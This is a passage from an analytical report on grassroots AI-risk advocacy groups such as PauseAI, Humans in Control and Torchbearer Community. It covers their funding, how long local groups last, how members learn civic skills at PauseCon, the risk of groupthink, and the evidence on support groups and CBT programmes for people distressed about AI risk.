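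Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team* explains that Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who also founded the AI company Conjecture, launched the group in 2025 because legislators needed to hear from ordinary citizens as well as technical experts. The group began by advocating for laws against existential risk from AI and plans to take on other urgent problems later. Both founders say they were looking for a community of people who wanted to do good in line with humanist values and couldn't find one.

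Prospective members should share an outlook as well as a worry. Torchbearer Community's *Join us* invites people who are concerned about unchecked AI and interested in "humanist frameworks for a better future". The group's members work in fields from law and education to marketing and biotechnology. The nine people on its introductory page, apart from the founders, live in Britain, Germany, Australia and the United States. Such a scattered membership can bring useful skills together, but it may leave each person with no other members nearby.

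Torchbearer Community's introductory page doesn't describe how a new member becomes a leader, which makes the group harder to compare with the other two. A shared philosophy may keep members together when there is little news about AI or their first campaign fails, but it may also put off people who only want a law passed.

| | PauseAI | Humans in Control | Torchbearer Community |
|---|---|---|---|
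| Basic unit | Local groups and national chapters | Volunteer teams and chapters, with remote work | An international community |
| What members commit to | A code of conduct and a common message | Recurring time and charge of a team or project | Shared humanist aims |
| How leaders develop | Existing organisers train new ones | Paid staff train volunteers, who build teams | No published route on its introductory page |

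### Why groups end

Da Rui and Fournes describe the early growth of PauseAI's local groups as "a bit of a random walk", because a group could end when one or two main volunteers moved away or became busy.

A second organiser can make a group much more likely to survive. Suppose that each organiser has a 30% chance of leaving in any year, that they leave independently, and that a group replaces anyone it loses as long as at least one organiser remains. A group with one organiser then has a 66% chance of ending within three years. The chance is 25% with two organisers and 8% with three.

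Real groups will do worse than this, because departures are often connected. Students who found a society together tend to graduate at the same time. When one of two organisers leaves, the other has twice as much work and more reason to leave too. A partner from a different year or workplace is therefore a better choice than a close friend with the same timetable, even if the friend is easier to recruit.

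Some groups probably also fade because the organiser never hands anything over. If only the organiser has the password to the mailing list and knows who booked the room, members can't easily continue alone. PauseAI's rule for its staff, that anything not written down does not exist, would be useful to a group of six.

Paid staff also leave. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* announced the departure of Ella Hughes, its organising director and first full-time employee, after a year. Salaries let people organise full-time but don't guarantee that the same people will be there when a local group needs them.

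Nobody knows how often AI-risk groups close. The AISafety.com directory lists a few inactive groups, but it omits those that closed before anyone listed them and may have removed others. A group can also stop meeting long before anyone updates its page.

### How much money groups need

A local group can run on almost no money, since it can meet in a library and its members can print their own flyers. Money matters more for the organisations that train local leaders, visit them and answer their questions.

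PauseAI says it spent under $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026 while building a presence in more than 15 countries. That is less than $200,000 a year on average. Fournes notes that the Future of Life Institute, a large nonprofit concerned with AI risk, spent $17 million in 2024. He says the difference in spending partly explains why a statement from the institute attracted far more signatures than a similar one from PauseAI.

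PauseAI used to depend much less on donations. In an older funding plan, it wrote that it spent very little because almost everyone volunteered, and that it had about €90,000 in the bank. By mid-2026 it needed $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team and two annual training conferences going. With about $1 million a year, it would hire more regional organisers and provide meaningful seed funding for new chapters, and with $3.5 million it would expand much further. Hiring staff made PauseAI more professional, but it also meant the organisation could fail if donations fell short.

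A shortage of staff limits how many people PauseAI can take in. About 200 people apply to volunteer each month, and talking to each of them for an hour would take more time than one full-time employee works in a month.

PauseAI's national chapters increasingly have to raise their own money. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that chapters were becoming separate legal entities. His chapter cost about £100,000 a year. PauseAI's central organisation had paid all of this so far but could do so only until the end of June 2026, and the chapter had no money yet for the months after that.

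PauseAI France is further along, with more than a hundred paying members, staff on its own payroll, and ten local groups founded in about six months. PauseAI calls it the first self-sustaining chapter. Subscriptions alone may not sustain it. If a hundred members each paid €10 a month, the chapter would receive €12,000 a year, well short of one ordinary salary. But paying members provide a steadier income than a single large grant, and a monthly payment is some evidence of commitment.

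PauseAI as a whole expected to run out of money in October 2026. During the summer, Fournes announced that a significant donation should fund it for about two more months, until around December. If fundraising failed, PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers. A director of PauseAI Australia said its volunteers would keep working even if the central organisation stopped for a time, although they would miss its support. The chapters with the fewest paid staff may therefore be the safest from a funding crisis, even if they can do less.

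PauseAI was still active in September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation brought a rush of public attention. Fournes urged people in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians, and wrote that his organisation was short of capacity. The opportunity PauseAI had been preparing for came only weeks before its original deadline. It is unclear whether PauseAI has since found enough money for 2027.

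Other groups are short of money too. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote in late November that grassroots organisations had received very little compared with the rest of AI safety, and needed more money within weeks rather than months. Gates adds that underfunded organisations can become so anxious about scarcity that they miss chances to achieve something ambitious. Gates founded Humans in Control, so is not a neutral judge, and the organisations in the article mostly wrote their own descriptions. But PauseAI's finances are consistent with the claim that grassroots groups are underfunded.

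Donors can also bring awkward obligations. Humans in Control accepts gifts from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. It also keeps two accounts for legal reasons. Tax-deductible donations pay for education, training and chapters, while donations for its work with election candidates go into a separate fund and are not tax-deductible. A volunteer-run group that starts to campaign in elections may not know about these rules.

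### Lessons from the Sierra Club

The best evidence on what makes local campaign groups effective comes from the older environmental movement. In *Leadership, Membership, and Voice*, Andrews, Ganz and colleagues (2010) surveyed leaders of local organisations within the Sierra Club, a large American environmental association. The club's 62 state or regional chapters and 343 local groups were unusually easy to compare because they all belonged to the same national organisation and were led by elected volunteers.

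Andrews and colleagues examined three kinds of effectiveness. Public influence meant that the authorities took a group seriously and that it regularly won political disputes. Member engagement meant that members took an active part in the group's work rather than just paying a subscription and reading a newsletter. Leader development meant that the group recruited, trained and kept skilled leaders. Groups varied widely on all three, and a group could do well on one while struggling with another.

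The researchers then compared possible explanations for a group's success. It might have had sympathetic politicians and many other civic organisations around it, or more money and members. Success might instead have depended on how its leaders worked together, how they built up the group's abilities, and which activities they ran. Resources and a favourable setting made a modest difference, but leadership practices explained far more of the variation, and the evidence for their importance was strong on all three measures.

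This is encouraging for an organiser in an unpromising town, but the study doesn't prove that better practices caused the success. The researchers accounted for differences in resources and setting, but they did not assign leadership practices to groups at random. Capable people may prefer to lead groups that are already doing well, and a group with many active members can share its work more easily.

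With that caution, the findings support the parts of PauseAI's design that shape how organisers work together, such as the German chapter's visits and monthly calls, and the guide's advice to find a partner and give each volunteer a role. The brand licence and messaging rules may prevent serious trouble, but they don't help people learn to lead. Humans in Control comes closest to what the study recommends because its whole structure is built around developing leaders, although it has existed for less than a year. No one can judge Torchbearer Community by the same standard until it shows how its members learn to lead.

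Sierra Club members also elected their leaders, a practice AI-risk groups could copy at no cost. Regular elections make a group consider who might take over, whereas a leader who simply emerges, as in the German procedure, can stay until they move away. A group of eight may find a formal ballot silly, but it could still agree that nobody will run it for more than a year without training a deputy.

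The survey covered only groups that existed, so its finding about money helps distinguish effective groups from ineffective ones but is little help in explaining why others had closed. Andrews and colleagues cite studies of survival that give resources a larger role. Minkoff found that American women's and racial-ethnic organisations with more members were less likely to disband between 1955 and 1985. Cress and Snow found that material resources helped local organisations of homeless people to stay viable. Sierra Club groups also had the support of an established national organisation, which PauseAI's chapters can't count on. Even a well-led chapter needs money to pay an organiser once the grant has run out.

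## What members learn together

In the Sierra Club, the way leaders worked mattered more than money, so an AI-risk group with little money has good reason to develop its members' abilities. Members can learn about AI risk, including what the companies are building, why some researchers expect a catastrophe and why others don't. They can also learn practical skills, such as running a meeting, speaking in public or getting an appointment with a politician. Someone can be good at one and not the other. A good campaigner, for example, may struggle to explain how an AI system learns.

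### Why civic skills matter

Political scientists call the practical abilities civic skills. Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995), in *Beyond SES*, define them as the communication and organisational capacities that political activity requires. Researchers had long known that socioeconomic status (SES) predicts who takes part in politics. Brady and colleagues argue that it does so because taking part requires time, money and civic skills, which people of different status have in different amounts. People start to acquire civic skills early in life and keep developing them as adults, often in places with no political purpose, such as workplaces, clubs, churches and synagogues. Someone who organises a church fair, for example, practises many of the skills needed to organise a public meeting.

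Skills probably lead to later participation because they make each act easier. Someone who has written to a politician before can do it again in half an hour, while a beginner may spend an evening on it and give up. Skills also aren't used up, as money is.

According to reading notes on *Brady, Verba and Schlozman*, donations depend mostly on income and voting mostly on interest in politics. Volunteering depends on interest and even more on civic skills, but not on income. AI-risk groups mainly ask people for their time, so members' civic skills matter more to these groups than members' income.

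A selection effect could also produce this pattern, since confident people may seek out both clubs and politics. Brady and colleagues tried to address this by controlling for political interest and using two-stage least squares, a statistical method for cases where cause and effect could run in both directions. The method depends on assumptions that are hard to check, so the finding is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but stronger than a simple correlation.

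### Reading groups and courses

In a reading group, members read the same chapter or paper and then meet to discuss it. A facilitated course adds a syllabus, an end date and someone who leads the discussion.

Learning about AI risk can apparently lead people towards the AI industry as well as into opposition to it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a community worried about AI risk. The student reads books like *Superintelligence*, follows debates on online forums and decides to work on reducing the risks. The student then takes a job building large language models at a technology company and reads safety research in the evenings. According to the paper, many details of this story match a real career path. That path would dismay many campaigners, who want those companies to stop.

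Few figures exist on what students do after a course. *Field Building Analysis*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, reports that 37% of the 2022 cohort of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, work full-time in the field. That share is high, but it has no comparison group, and some of these people were probably looking for jobs in the field before the course began. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

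Reading groups can also teach civic skills if members take turns leading, rather than leaving every session to the founder. According to PauseAI's guide for local organisers, the chair settles in advance how the group will make decisions, keeps to one item at a time, stops anyone from dominating and makes sure somebody takes notes. If the discussion stalls, the chair can ask each person to speak in turn, or split the group into pairs and then bring everyone back together. A student who has chaired six sessions has learned skills that are useful well beyond AI.

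### Library workshops

The AI Safety Awareness Project's workshops reach people who would never sign up for a course. Chi Hack Night's *Online* (2026), which announces a talk by the project to a civic technology group in Chicago, lists partners including six state libraries, from Hawaii to Rhode Island; the public library systems of Chicago, Seattle and Oakland; and dozens of individual branches. The project trains library staff as well as holding sessions for the public. The staff training may be the more lasting part of its work, because librarians can keep answering questions after the visiting speaker has left. Andres Ramirez, who builds these partnerships, uses communication skills learned in technology sales.

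A workshop that only explains AI may leave people wondering what to do about it. *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), by the American research institute Data & Society, describes what audiences said at a series of events with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025. People were anxious about AI, including many who used it every day, and many were eager to find ways of acting together. Data & Society concludes that besides "AI literacy", which often means learning to use the tools, people need to know where they can influence decisions, such as in union bargaining, local permits for data centres and school purchasing. It plans to write courses on this with local partners until 2029.

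People who choose to attend an event about AI and then give feedback are probably keener to act than most library users, and Data & Society was about to launch a programme to meet the need it had found. But organisers can easily give people something to do. PauseAI's guide suggests following a public talk with a letter-writing session, where people write to their representatives by hand and organisers provide envelopes and stamps. Everyone then practises a civic skill at least once. A public library might be unwilling to run the letter-writing session itself, since the letters ask for a particular policy.

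### The PauseCon conferences

PauseAI, the international federation, teaches civic skills mainly at PauseCon, a free training conference for volunteers. The first took place in London in June 2025. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* advertised training in community building, social media and digital organising, followed by a protest. Participants also practised handing out flyers. About 60 volunteers came, according to Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, or "over 50" according to PauseAI's newsletter. The event page lists 96 people as having gone, but that count probably includes some who registered and didn't attend.

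About 80 people from 15 countries attended the second conference, in Brussels in February 2026. PauseAI offered workshops on campaign strategy, communications and community organising, and participants made placards for a protest. They could also attend a conference in the European Parliament and watch experienced advocates and politicians discuss AI policy. A third conference returned to London that September. According to PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026*, it included a canvassing session so that people could try out what they had just learned. The event page lists 107 attendees, but the true number was nearer 70 if that count is as inflated as the one from 2025 seems to be.

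Organisers credit the conferences with a good deal of later activity. Miller says the German chapter left London with renewed purpose and then collected about 150 professors' signatures for a petition. He also says the event inspired one volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, to initiate and fund the Brussels conference. Da Rui and Fournes report that within weeks of Brussels, participants had founded PauseAI Belgium, launched the year's largest AI safety events in Czechia and begun exploring lawsuits over government negligence. A software developer who went to Brussels wrote that they had never before met anyone in person who shared their concern. They left their job and have volunteered full-time since March.

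The timing makes it plausible that the conferences helped, especially with the Belgian chapter. But all these claims come from organisers who were raising money or from a volunteer who loved the event, and none has a comparison group. PauseCon also selects for commitment. Applicants answer questions, and the 2026 page asks for people "willing and able to commit their time as a volunteer".

PauseAI could find out how much difference the training makes. The 2026 conference had a waiting list, so the organisers could allocate the last 20 places by lottery among equally suitable applicants, then ask everyone in the draw a year later what they had done since. The sample would be small, but even a rough comparison would be better evidence than a list of successes.

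### Learning to lobby in Washington

PauseAI US, the separate American organisation, also calls its conference PauseCon. *PauseCon US* announced four days of training in Washington in April 2026, including meetings with congressional offices. The most detailed account is *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by a participant who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI.

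At a lobbying workshop, volunteers learned which requests to make first and how to answer the common objection that China would never agree to stop. They then tried this out in meetings with congressional staff, which the organisers had scheduled for at least 60 people. One young man's hands were shaking when he went into a meeting, but he came out proud. A participant found that pairs worked best, with one person explaining the technology and the other handling policy.

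Volunteers also learned from each other. One local organiser described talking to people in the queue at a music festival, and others immediately started planning to do the same. Another had followed up with a representative's office for weeks until it agreed. Hearing about these ideas from someone who has tried them probably makes them seem more achievable than reading about them in a guide.

The participant's one regret was that volunteers got little practice at arranging meetings, which the participant considers one of the hardest steps, because PauseAI US had arranged them. This was sensible for a four-day event, since volunteers could otherwise have travelled across the country and failed to get an appointment. But some may have learned how to conduct a meeting without learning how to arrange one.

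### How Australian volunteers learned to contact politicians

PauseAI Australia had to learn that step without a conference. Gould, a maths teacher and founding director who describes himself as having "no connections", started contacting politicians in early 2025. Another co-founder, who began volunteering later, had the discouraging start described earlier and spent six hours on their first email. At the first meeting, the politician's staffer said no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The co-founder found this hard to believe, because polls showed most Australians were worried, but later concluded that people can be concerned about something without ever contacting anyone about it.

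The chapter has since turned these experiences into a routine. Volunteers share sample emails and compare the replies they receive. They tell newcomers that getting in touch matters more than perfect wording. Newcomers can take an experienced companion to their first meeting or talk it over with one afterwards. In PauseAI Australia's *Letter writing workshop (online)*, people split into small groups after a short introduction and help each other write their next letter. Complete beginners are welcome. The event page listed two people as going.

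This works much like an apprenticeship. A newcomer copies an example, tries it with help and later helps someone else. The last step spreads the skill and is also the easiest to skip. The chapter will send an experienced volunteer to meet a politician on someone else's behalf. When a letter from a volunteer in Tasmania led to an offer of a meeting, for example, Gould went instead. This is kind to shy volunteers and makes good use of the invitation, but the volunteer in Tasmania has never met a politician about AI. They would have learned more by going with Gould, even if they had said nothing.

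In a 2026 grant application, PauseAI Australia wrote that its core volunteers had no background in advocacy and had taught themselves. It asked for money to send people to the September PauseCon in London, and in the end planned to send one person, the organiser of its Perth group. The chapter promised to hold a training session for all Australian volunteers within four weeks of the conference, record it for those who missed it, and hold at least ten meetings with members of parliament within six months.

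The six months run until early March 2027. Even if the chapter reaches ten meetings, it will be hard to tell whether the training was responsible. Its volunteers had already met more than 20 federal and state politicians in roughly a year and a half, or about seven every six months, and three more people had joined the core team since July. The chapter would learn more by recording who attends each meeting, because ten meetings would show that the skill had spread if ten first-time volunteers held them, but not if Gould held them all.

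### Whether close groups teach people to agree

People who learn from each other in a group may also come to think alike. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping networks have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In their view, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. If the people who choose the reading also give career advice and know the funders, a student who rejects the argument may worry about losing career help and funding.

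*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, makes a similar complaint about professional researchers. Many of them live near each other, work together and date each other, and they rely on a small circle of funders. The article warns that groupthink can pass for truth in such a setting. One of those funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also Transformer's main funder, which the publication discloses. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in mainstream venues. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

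*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten AI safety papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations, which suggests that the researchers had not stopped questioning themselves. The sample is very small, one person did all the coding, and there was no matching sample of mainstream AI papers, which may be no better.

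All of this concerns a professional field, and members of a local campaign group rarely depend on each other for jobs. They do hear mostly one side, however. Psychologists use the term group polarisation for the tendency of people who already lean the same way to hold a more extreme view after discussing it. If everyone at a meeting is worried about AI, most of the new arguments anyone hears will be reasons to worry more. No one seems to have run an experiment to see whether this happens in AI-risk groups. (Closed groups can also escalate in more dangerous ways, which a later section covers.)

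People who study the same evidence may agree because the evidence is good, so agreement alone doesn't prove that a group has gone wrong. How the group treats someone who objects matters more. The Undenial Club asks participants to accept the most alarming warnings instead of debating them, so it is a poor place to find out whether those warnings are right, though that was never its purpose.

Mixed membership should help, because people with different worries bring different arguments. In February 2026, PauseAI marched in London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the present harms of AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that respectful disagreement was welcome at the closing assembly. One attendee recalled that the assembly changed nobody's mind. If so, that is disappointing for a campaigner, but it suggests that people felt free to keep their own views.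 A single afternoon among strangers is a weak test, though, because the pressure to agree is probably greater among friends who meet every week.

Mixed membership also doesn't guarantee open disagreement. PauseAI's chapters attract people with different concerns, but every chapter must keep to the federation's public positions. A campaign's need for a consistent message can conflict with a study group's need for members who will say that the message might be wrong. A local group that both campaigns and studies could keep the two activities apart, for example by holding reading discussions on a different evening and inviting people who oppose a pause.

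The participant in Washington disagreed with PauseAI US less than they had expected to. Online arguments may have given them a false impression that meeting people corrected, or four days among brave and friendly volunteers may have made the platform more appealing than its arguments deserved. It isn't clear from the participant's account which happened. A reader of the account attacked PauseAI US for supporting only some technical safety research, calling that position "insane". The participant defended part of the position and explained where their own view differed, so other volunteers could read an objection they might not have heard at the conference.

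Groups can make such objections part of the routine. When members speak in turn, the later speakers have already heard what the earlier ones think. Members could instead anonymously write down how likely they think a catastrophe is and the best argument against their own view, before a course and again at the end. If the estimates converge while the counterarguments get weaker, the course has probably done more to make members agree than to teach them about AI.

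## Distress about AI risk and the support groups give

Learning about AI risk can frighten people, and some are already frightened when they arrive at their first meeting. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports that more people are taking their worries about AI to therapists. Nobody seems to have measured how common such distress is in campaign chapters or among people who attend library workshops. The closest figures come from people who work on large global problems.

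### The 2026 survey

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who founded the psychological tools website Clearer Thinking, and his team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. He discussed the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and the podcast's interviewer puts the sample at about 80 (Rodriguez, 2026). Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

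Respondents chose a median of six psychological challenges from a list. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (the fear of not being good enough for one's position, 60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), work-related relationship difficulties (28%) or fear of death (22%). 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

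These figures may make the distress sound worse than it was. Very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Greenberg also points out that "burnout" can mean anything from losing some motivation to feeling too stressed to function.

The way the team recruited people may also have skewed the results. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, to an anonymous survey about "psychological challenges". People who had such challenges were probably more likely to respond. Suppose 1,000 people saw the invitation and 400 of them had experienced burnout. If 48 of those 400 responded, along with 33 of the other 600, then 59% of respondents would report burnout even though the true rate was 40%. The invitation welcomed people who had left the field, which helps, but they would have seen it only if they still read the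 forum.

*Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports more positive results from a broader survey, the 2022 EA Survey, which was not specifically about mental health. Most respondents said effective altruism had been neutral or good for their mental health. This survey probably has the opposite bias, understating harm, because people whom the movement had harmed were less likely to still be around to answer.

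The 2026 survey provides limited evidence about volunteers or the worried public. A PauseAI volunteer with an ordinary job may never feel like an imposter at work but may feel guilty about evenings spent at home. Most of the worried public has no AI work to switch off from. The figures are uncertain even for AI safety professionals, because the survey combines responses from people who fear extinction and people who work on factory farming.

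### AI risk or insecure work?

In an online discussion of the survey, one critic called it partly true but flattering to say that people who work on AI risk are distressed because they think everyone might die. The critic suggested that AI safety may simply have reproduced a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. To support this, the critic used an AI model to find figures on early-career academics, who face similar pressures without expecting a catastrophe.

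| | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% had them frequently (302 PhD students in Australia) |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% had clinically significant symptoms (15,626 PhD students in nine studies) |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression (a pooled analysis of PhD students) |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely (222 doctoral researchers around Berlin, during the pandemic) |
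| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns (7,600 postdocs) |

Most of these rows compare different things. Ordinary worry is much more common than clinical anxiety, so the gap between 54% and 17% means very little. The academics do slightly worse in the last row, which is the closest match.

Another participant replied that academia is notorious for poor pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety is fairly well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, something else must be distressing them, and the danger from AI is an obvious candidate.

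The critic answered that much AI safety work is insecure as well. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, while training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months, after which fellows have to apply for something else. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for a single moment and the second covers a year, but they suggest that many people are competing for few permanent positions.

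The critic's argument is stronger, at least for professionals. The survey's most common complaints would be familiar in any demanding office, while fear of death was the least common of the nine. But the two explanations can't be fully separated, because someone who believes there are only a few years left to prevent a catastrophe is more likely to take an insecure job and work through the weekend.

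To learn how much of the distress comes from fear of AI and how much from career pressure, researchers could compare AI safety staff on permanent contracts with those on short fellowships, or people who work on AI with people who work on animal welfare. Volunteers with secure jobs elsewhere would be especially informative, because they have the fear without the career pressure. The answer would affect what kind of help to offer, since support groups can't give people longer contracts.

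### Why friends and therapists can struggle to help

The coach whose clients complained of having to give friends twenty-minute explanations sees the same problem in therapy. A therapist has to understand a client's situation before discussing how the client is responding to it. A client worried about advanced AI may spend most of a session explaining what an AI agent is and why more computing power matters, and run out of time before discussing the anxiety. Some clients may also expect ridicule because prominent politicians and company leaders have publicly mocked such fears.

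Greenberg also describes a difficulty with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change habits of thought and behaviour that make them unhappy. A CBT therapist may ask a client to consider the evidence for and against a frightening thought. This works well for somebody who fears that an unanswered text means a friendship is over. But a person who has studied AI risk for years has already considered the evidence and concluded that the danger is real, so the exercise is no comfort.

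One remedy is to train therapists. Ramaiz, a clinician, found that few therapists knew what was happening in AI. In *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, Ramaiz (2026) announced two free online classes for licensed clinicians, to be held in January 2027, and a public directory of those who complete them.

It isn't clear how much specialist knowledge a therapist needs. According to a comment on *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, professionals who knew little about effective altruism seemed adequate if they were willing to listen and try to understand. A shortage of informed helpers may not be the main obstacle to getting support. Another coach, who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years, pointed to a directory of 80 providers and had received only about a dozen enquiries outside conferences.

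Greenberg advised leaving out most of the explanation. Someone can tell a friend that they have to think about AI all day and find it disturbing, without asking the friend to agree about extinction. He said most people will respond to the feelings of someone they care about, whereas an argument about the facts tends to push them away. Rodriguez was less sure, because she thought some of her friends and family would find her views so strange that they would struggle to sympathise.

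Each could be right about some friends. Greenberg's approach is easy to try and suits a person who mainly wants comfort. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to have children or leave a job, because that conversation depends on what they expect to happen. A group that shares the concern can discuss such decisions without a long explanation first.

### The Undenial Club

The Undenial Club was set up for people in that position. It held its first discussion, on denial, by video on PauseAI's chat server. The facilitator, Ori Nagel, had trained in peer support with a mental health association in San Francisco. Participants were to talk about their emotions and how they wanted to live from then on.

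The club's rule against debating the warnings solves the briefing problem, but it rests on a questionable comparison in the club's invitation, which likens the warnings to a doctor's diagnosis of terminal cancer. One of the two experts the invitation quotes, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, gave a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within twenty years. A patient with a 90% chance of surviving that long doesn't have a terminal diagnosis. The other expert, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was far more pessimistic, so someone who came because of Hinton's estimate might leave believing Yudkowsky's.

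Greenberg also uses a medical comparison, but his patient still has some chance of survival. He recommends that such a patient accept that they may well die while doing everything possible to live. Acceptance in this sense means no longer fighting the thought, which leaves more energy for fighting the danger. A peer group could encourage this attitude or could slide into resignation, and much would depend on the facilitator. A trained facilitator may also be quicker to notice a member in serious trouble. (The next section covers crises that ended in threats or violence.)

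The club also advertised an in-person meeting in San Francisco but cancelled it. It doesn't seem to have published attendance figures or asked participants whether the discussions helped.

### Timed sharing circles

The AI Feelings Circle is open to people with any view of AI, including enthusiasts. It meets online every second Saturday for an hour. Each person speaks for a set time without interruption, and then there is a second round. A moderator keeps time. People can just listen, use a false name or leave early, and nobody records the session.

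The organiser says that three to nine people usually attend. Each person would get about ten minutes per round in a group of three but only a little over three minutes in a group of nine, so the circle would have to split if it grew much larger. The organiser hopes that others will copy the format.

Timed speaking turns suit anxious newcomers, who don't have to compete for attention or defend their views, and nobody can cut them off with reassurance. A person who can't yet say what bothers them may recognise it in somebody else's account. But nobody can correct a speaker who has badly misunderstood the news, and a person who needs advice won't get much in three minutes.

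The organiser has published testimonials but no measurements. A short anonymous questionnaire before and after each session would show whether people usually leave feeling better, though not whether the improvement lasts.

### Rethink Wellbeing's therapy groups

Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that serves effective altruists, has collected much more data. Participants in its CBT Lab have included employees of AI safety organisations, though the programme is not specifically about AI. In the current version, groups of four to six peers meet online for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks, and again in the twelfth week (Rethink Wellbeing, 2026). A trained volunteer leads each session, and a clinical psychologist supervises the programme. Members read about a technique, practise it at home and discuss their progress with the group. Altogether, the course takes four to five hours a week.

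Participants pay only a deposit, normally $200, which they get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. The programme is not for emergencies, and the rules in Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of a Guided Online Self-Help Program* (2024) excluded people in acute crisis.

Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, followed 218 participants over three years. The team includes Rethink Wellbeing staff. Their measures included a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, on which 10 is a common threshold for moderate depression.

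| Year | Average depression score before | After 12 weeks | Average attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 83% |
| 2024 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 81% |
| 2025 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 90% |

Anxiety scores fell too, but the fall was statistically significant only in 2025. Participants also reported better wellbeing and productivity in all three years.

The attendance is impressive, since it is hard to keep people in a support group for two months. Guidance may have helped. In 2024, some people chose a version with fewer guided sessions and attended only 51% of those sessions. Their results weren't reliably worse, but the groups were small and people had chosen which version to join.

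It is much less certain that the programme caused the improvement. People tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel somewhat better three months later anyway. If similar people on a waiting list improved by 1.5 points, for example, only about one point of the 2025 improvement would be due to the groups. Kuhlmeier and colleagues had no such comparison and describe their findings as preliminary. Rethink Wellbeing advertises a "controlled clinical trial" but acknowledges that participants chose their own format and that every format was some kind of treatment.

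Rethink Wellbeing's claims about productivity need even more caution. Its *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024) reports a gain equivalent to eight extra working hours a week. Participants said they worked only 2.7 more hours, and the other 5.2 or so come from their own estimates of how much more productive they had become. The calculation also leaves out 11 of the 59 people who started, because they dropped out or didn't complete the final survey. If those 11 gained nothing, the average falls from 8 hours to about 6.5.

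Rethink Wellbeing says randomised trials have found that courses led by laypeople work about as well as one-to-one therapy. But its own researchers, Kuhlmeier and colleagues, write that most existing studies involve clinicians and patients with diagnosed problems, and that much less is known about online groups whose leaders have had minimal training. Rethink Wellbeing could test its programme fairly by randomly choosing which applicants start now and which wait three months.

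### Friendship within a chapter

Most members of a campaign chapter will never join a therapy group. Any emotional support they get will probably come over drinks after a meeting or on the way home from a protest. The software developer who first met others with the same fear at the Brussels PauseCon, for example, had gone there for campaign training.

Support can also come from doing practical work together. One commenter on the 2026 survey had worked in another safety-critical industry, where people responsible for similar hazards at different organisations met regularly to compare notes. The meetings were technical, but the commenter later realised how much it had helped to no longer face a problem alone. A chapter may give similar support when it helps a nervous volunteer prepare to meet a politician.

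Some indirect evidence suggests that friendship helps. Greenberg's team asked respondents what had helped them most, and of the things they had tried, talking to friends and family stood out, along with therapy and medication. But this doesn't show that friends in a chapter help as much as friends elsewhere, and many respondents advised newcomers to keep up relationships outside their field. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has visited the San Francisco Bay Area and found that people there couldn't have a conversation that wasn't about AI.

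A chapter can therefore support its members badly by taking up their whole social life. If two volunteers talk only about extinction, each may leave more worried than before. PauseAI's advice to hold game nights looks wise for this reason, provided that people do play games. Nobody has measured friendship or loneliness inside a campaign chapter. Three standard questions about loneliness, asked when someone joins and again six months later, would be a start. (Friendship may also be a reason for members to stay, which a later section considers.)

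### What climate groups can tell us

People who fear climate change have been forming support groups for longer than people who fear AI. A climate café is an informal gathering where people talk about how climate change makes them feel. Carbon Conversations is more structured, with a small group meeting six times with a facilitator to discuss climate change and their feelings about it. AI-risk groups have started to offer similar support.

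*A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* found 21 papers that recommended guiding distressed people towards supportive groups, most often mentioning Carbon Conversations as a model. Most of these papers gave practitioners' recommendations rather than testing whether groups work. According to *Maintaining Resilience and Well-Being in the Era of Climate Change*, researchers have done very little to evaluate any kind of help for eco-anxiety. The few studies it describes include a survey of people who had attended Carbon Conversations and interviews with seven activists who had discussed their dreams in a group. AI-risk groups therefore can't judge from the popularity of climate cafés whether to copy them.

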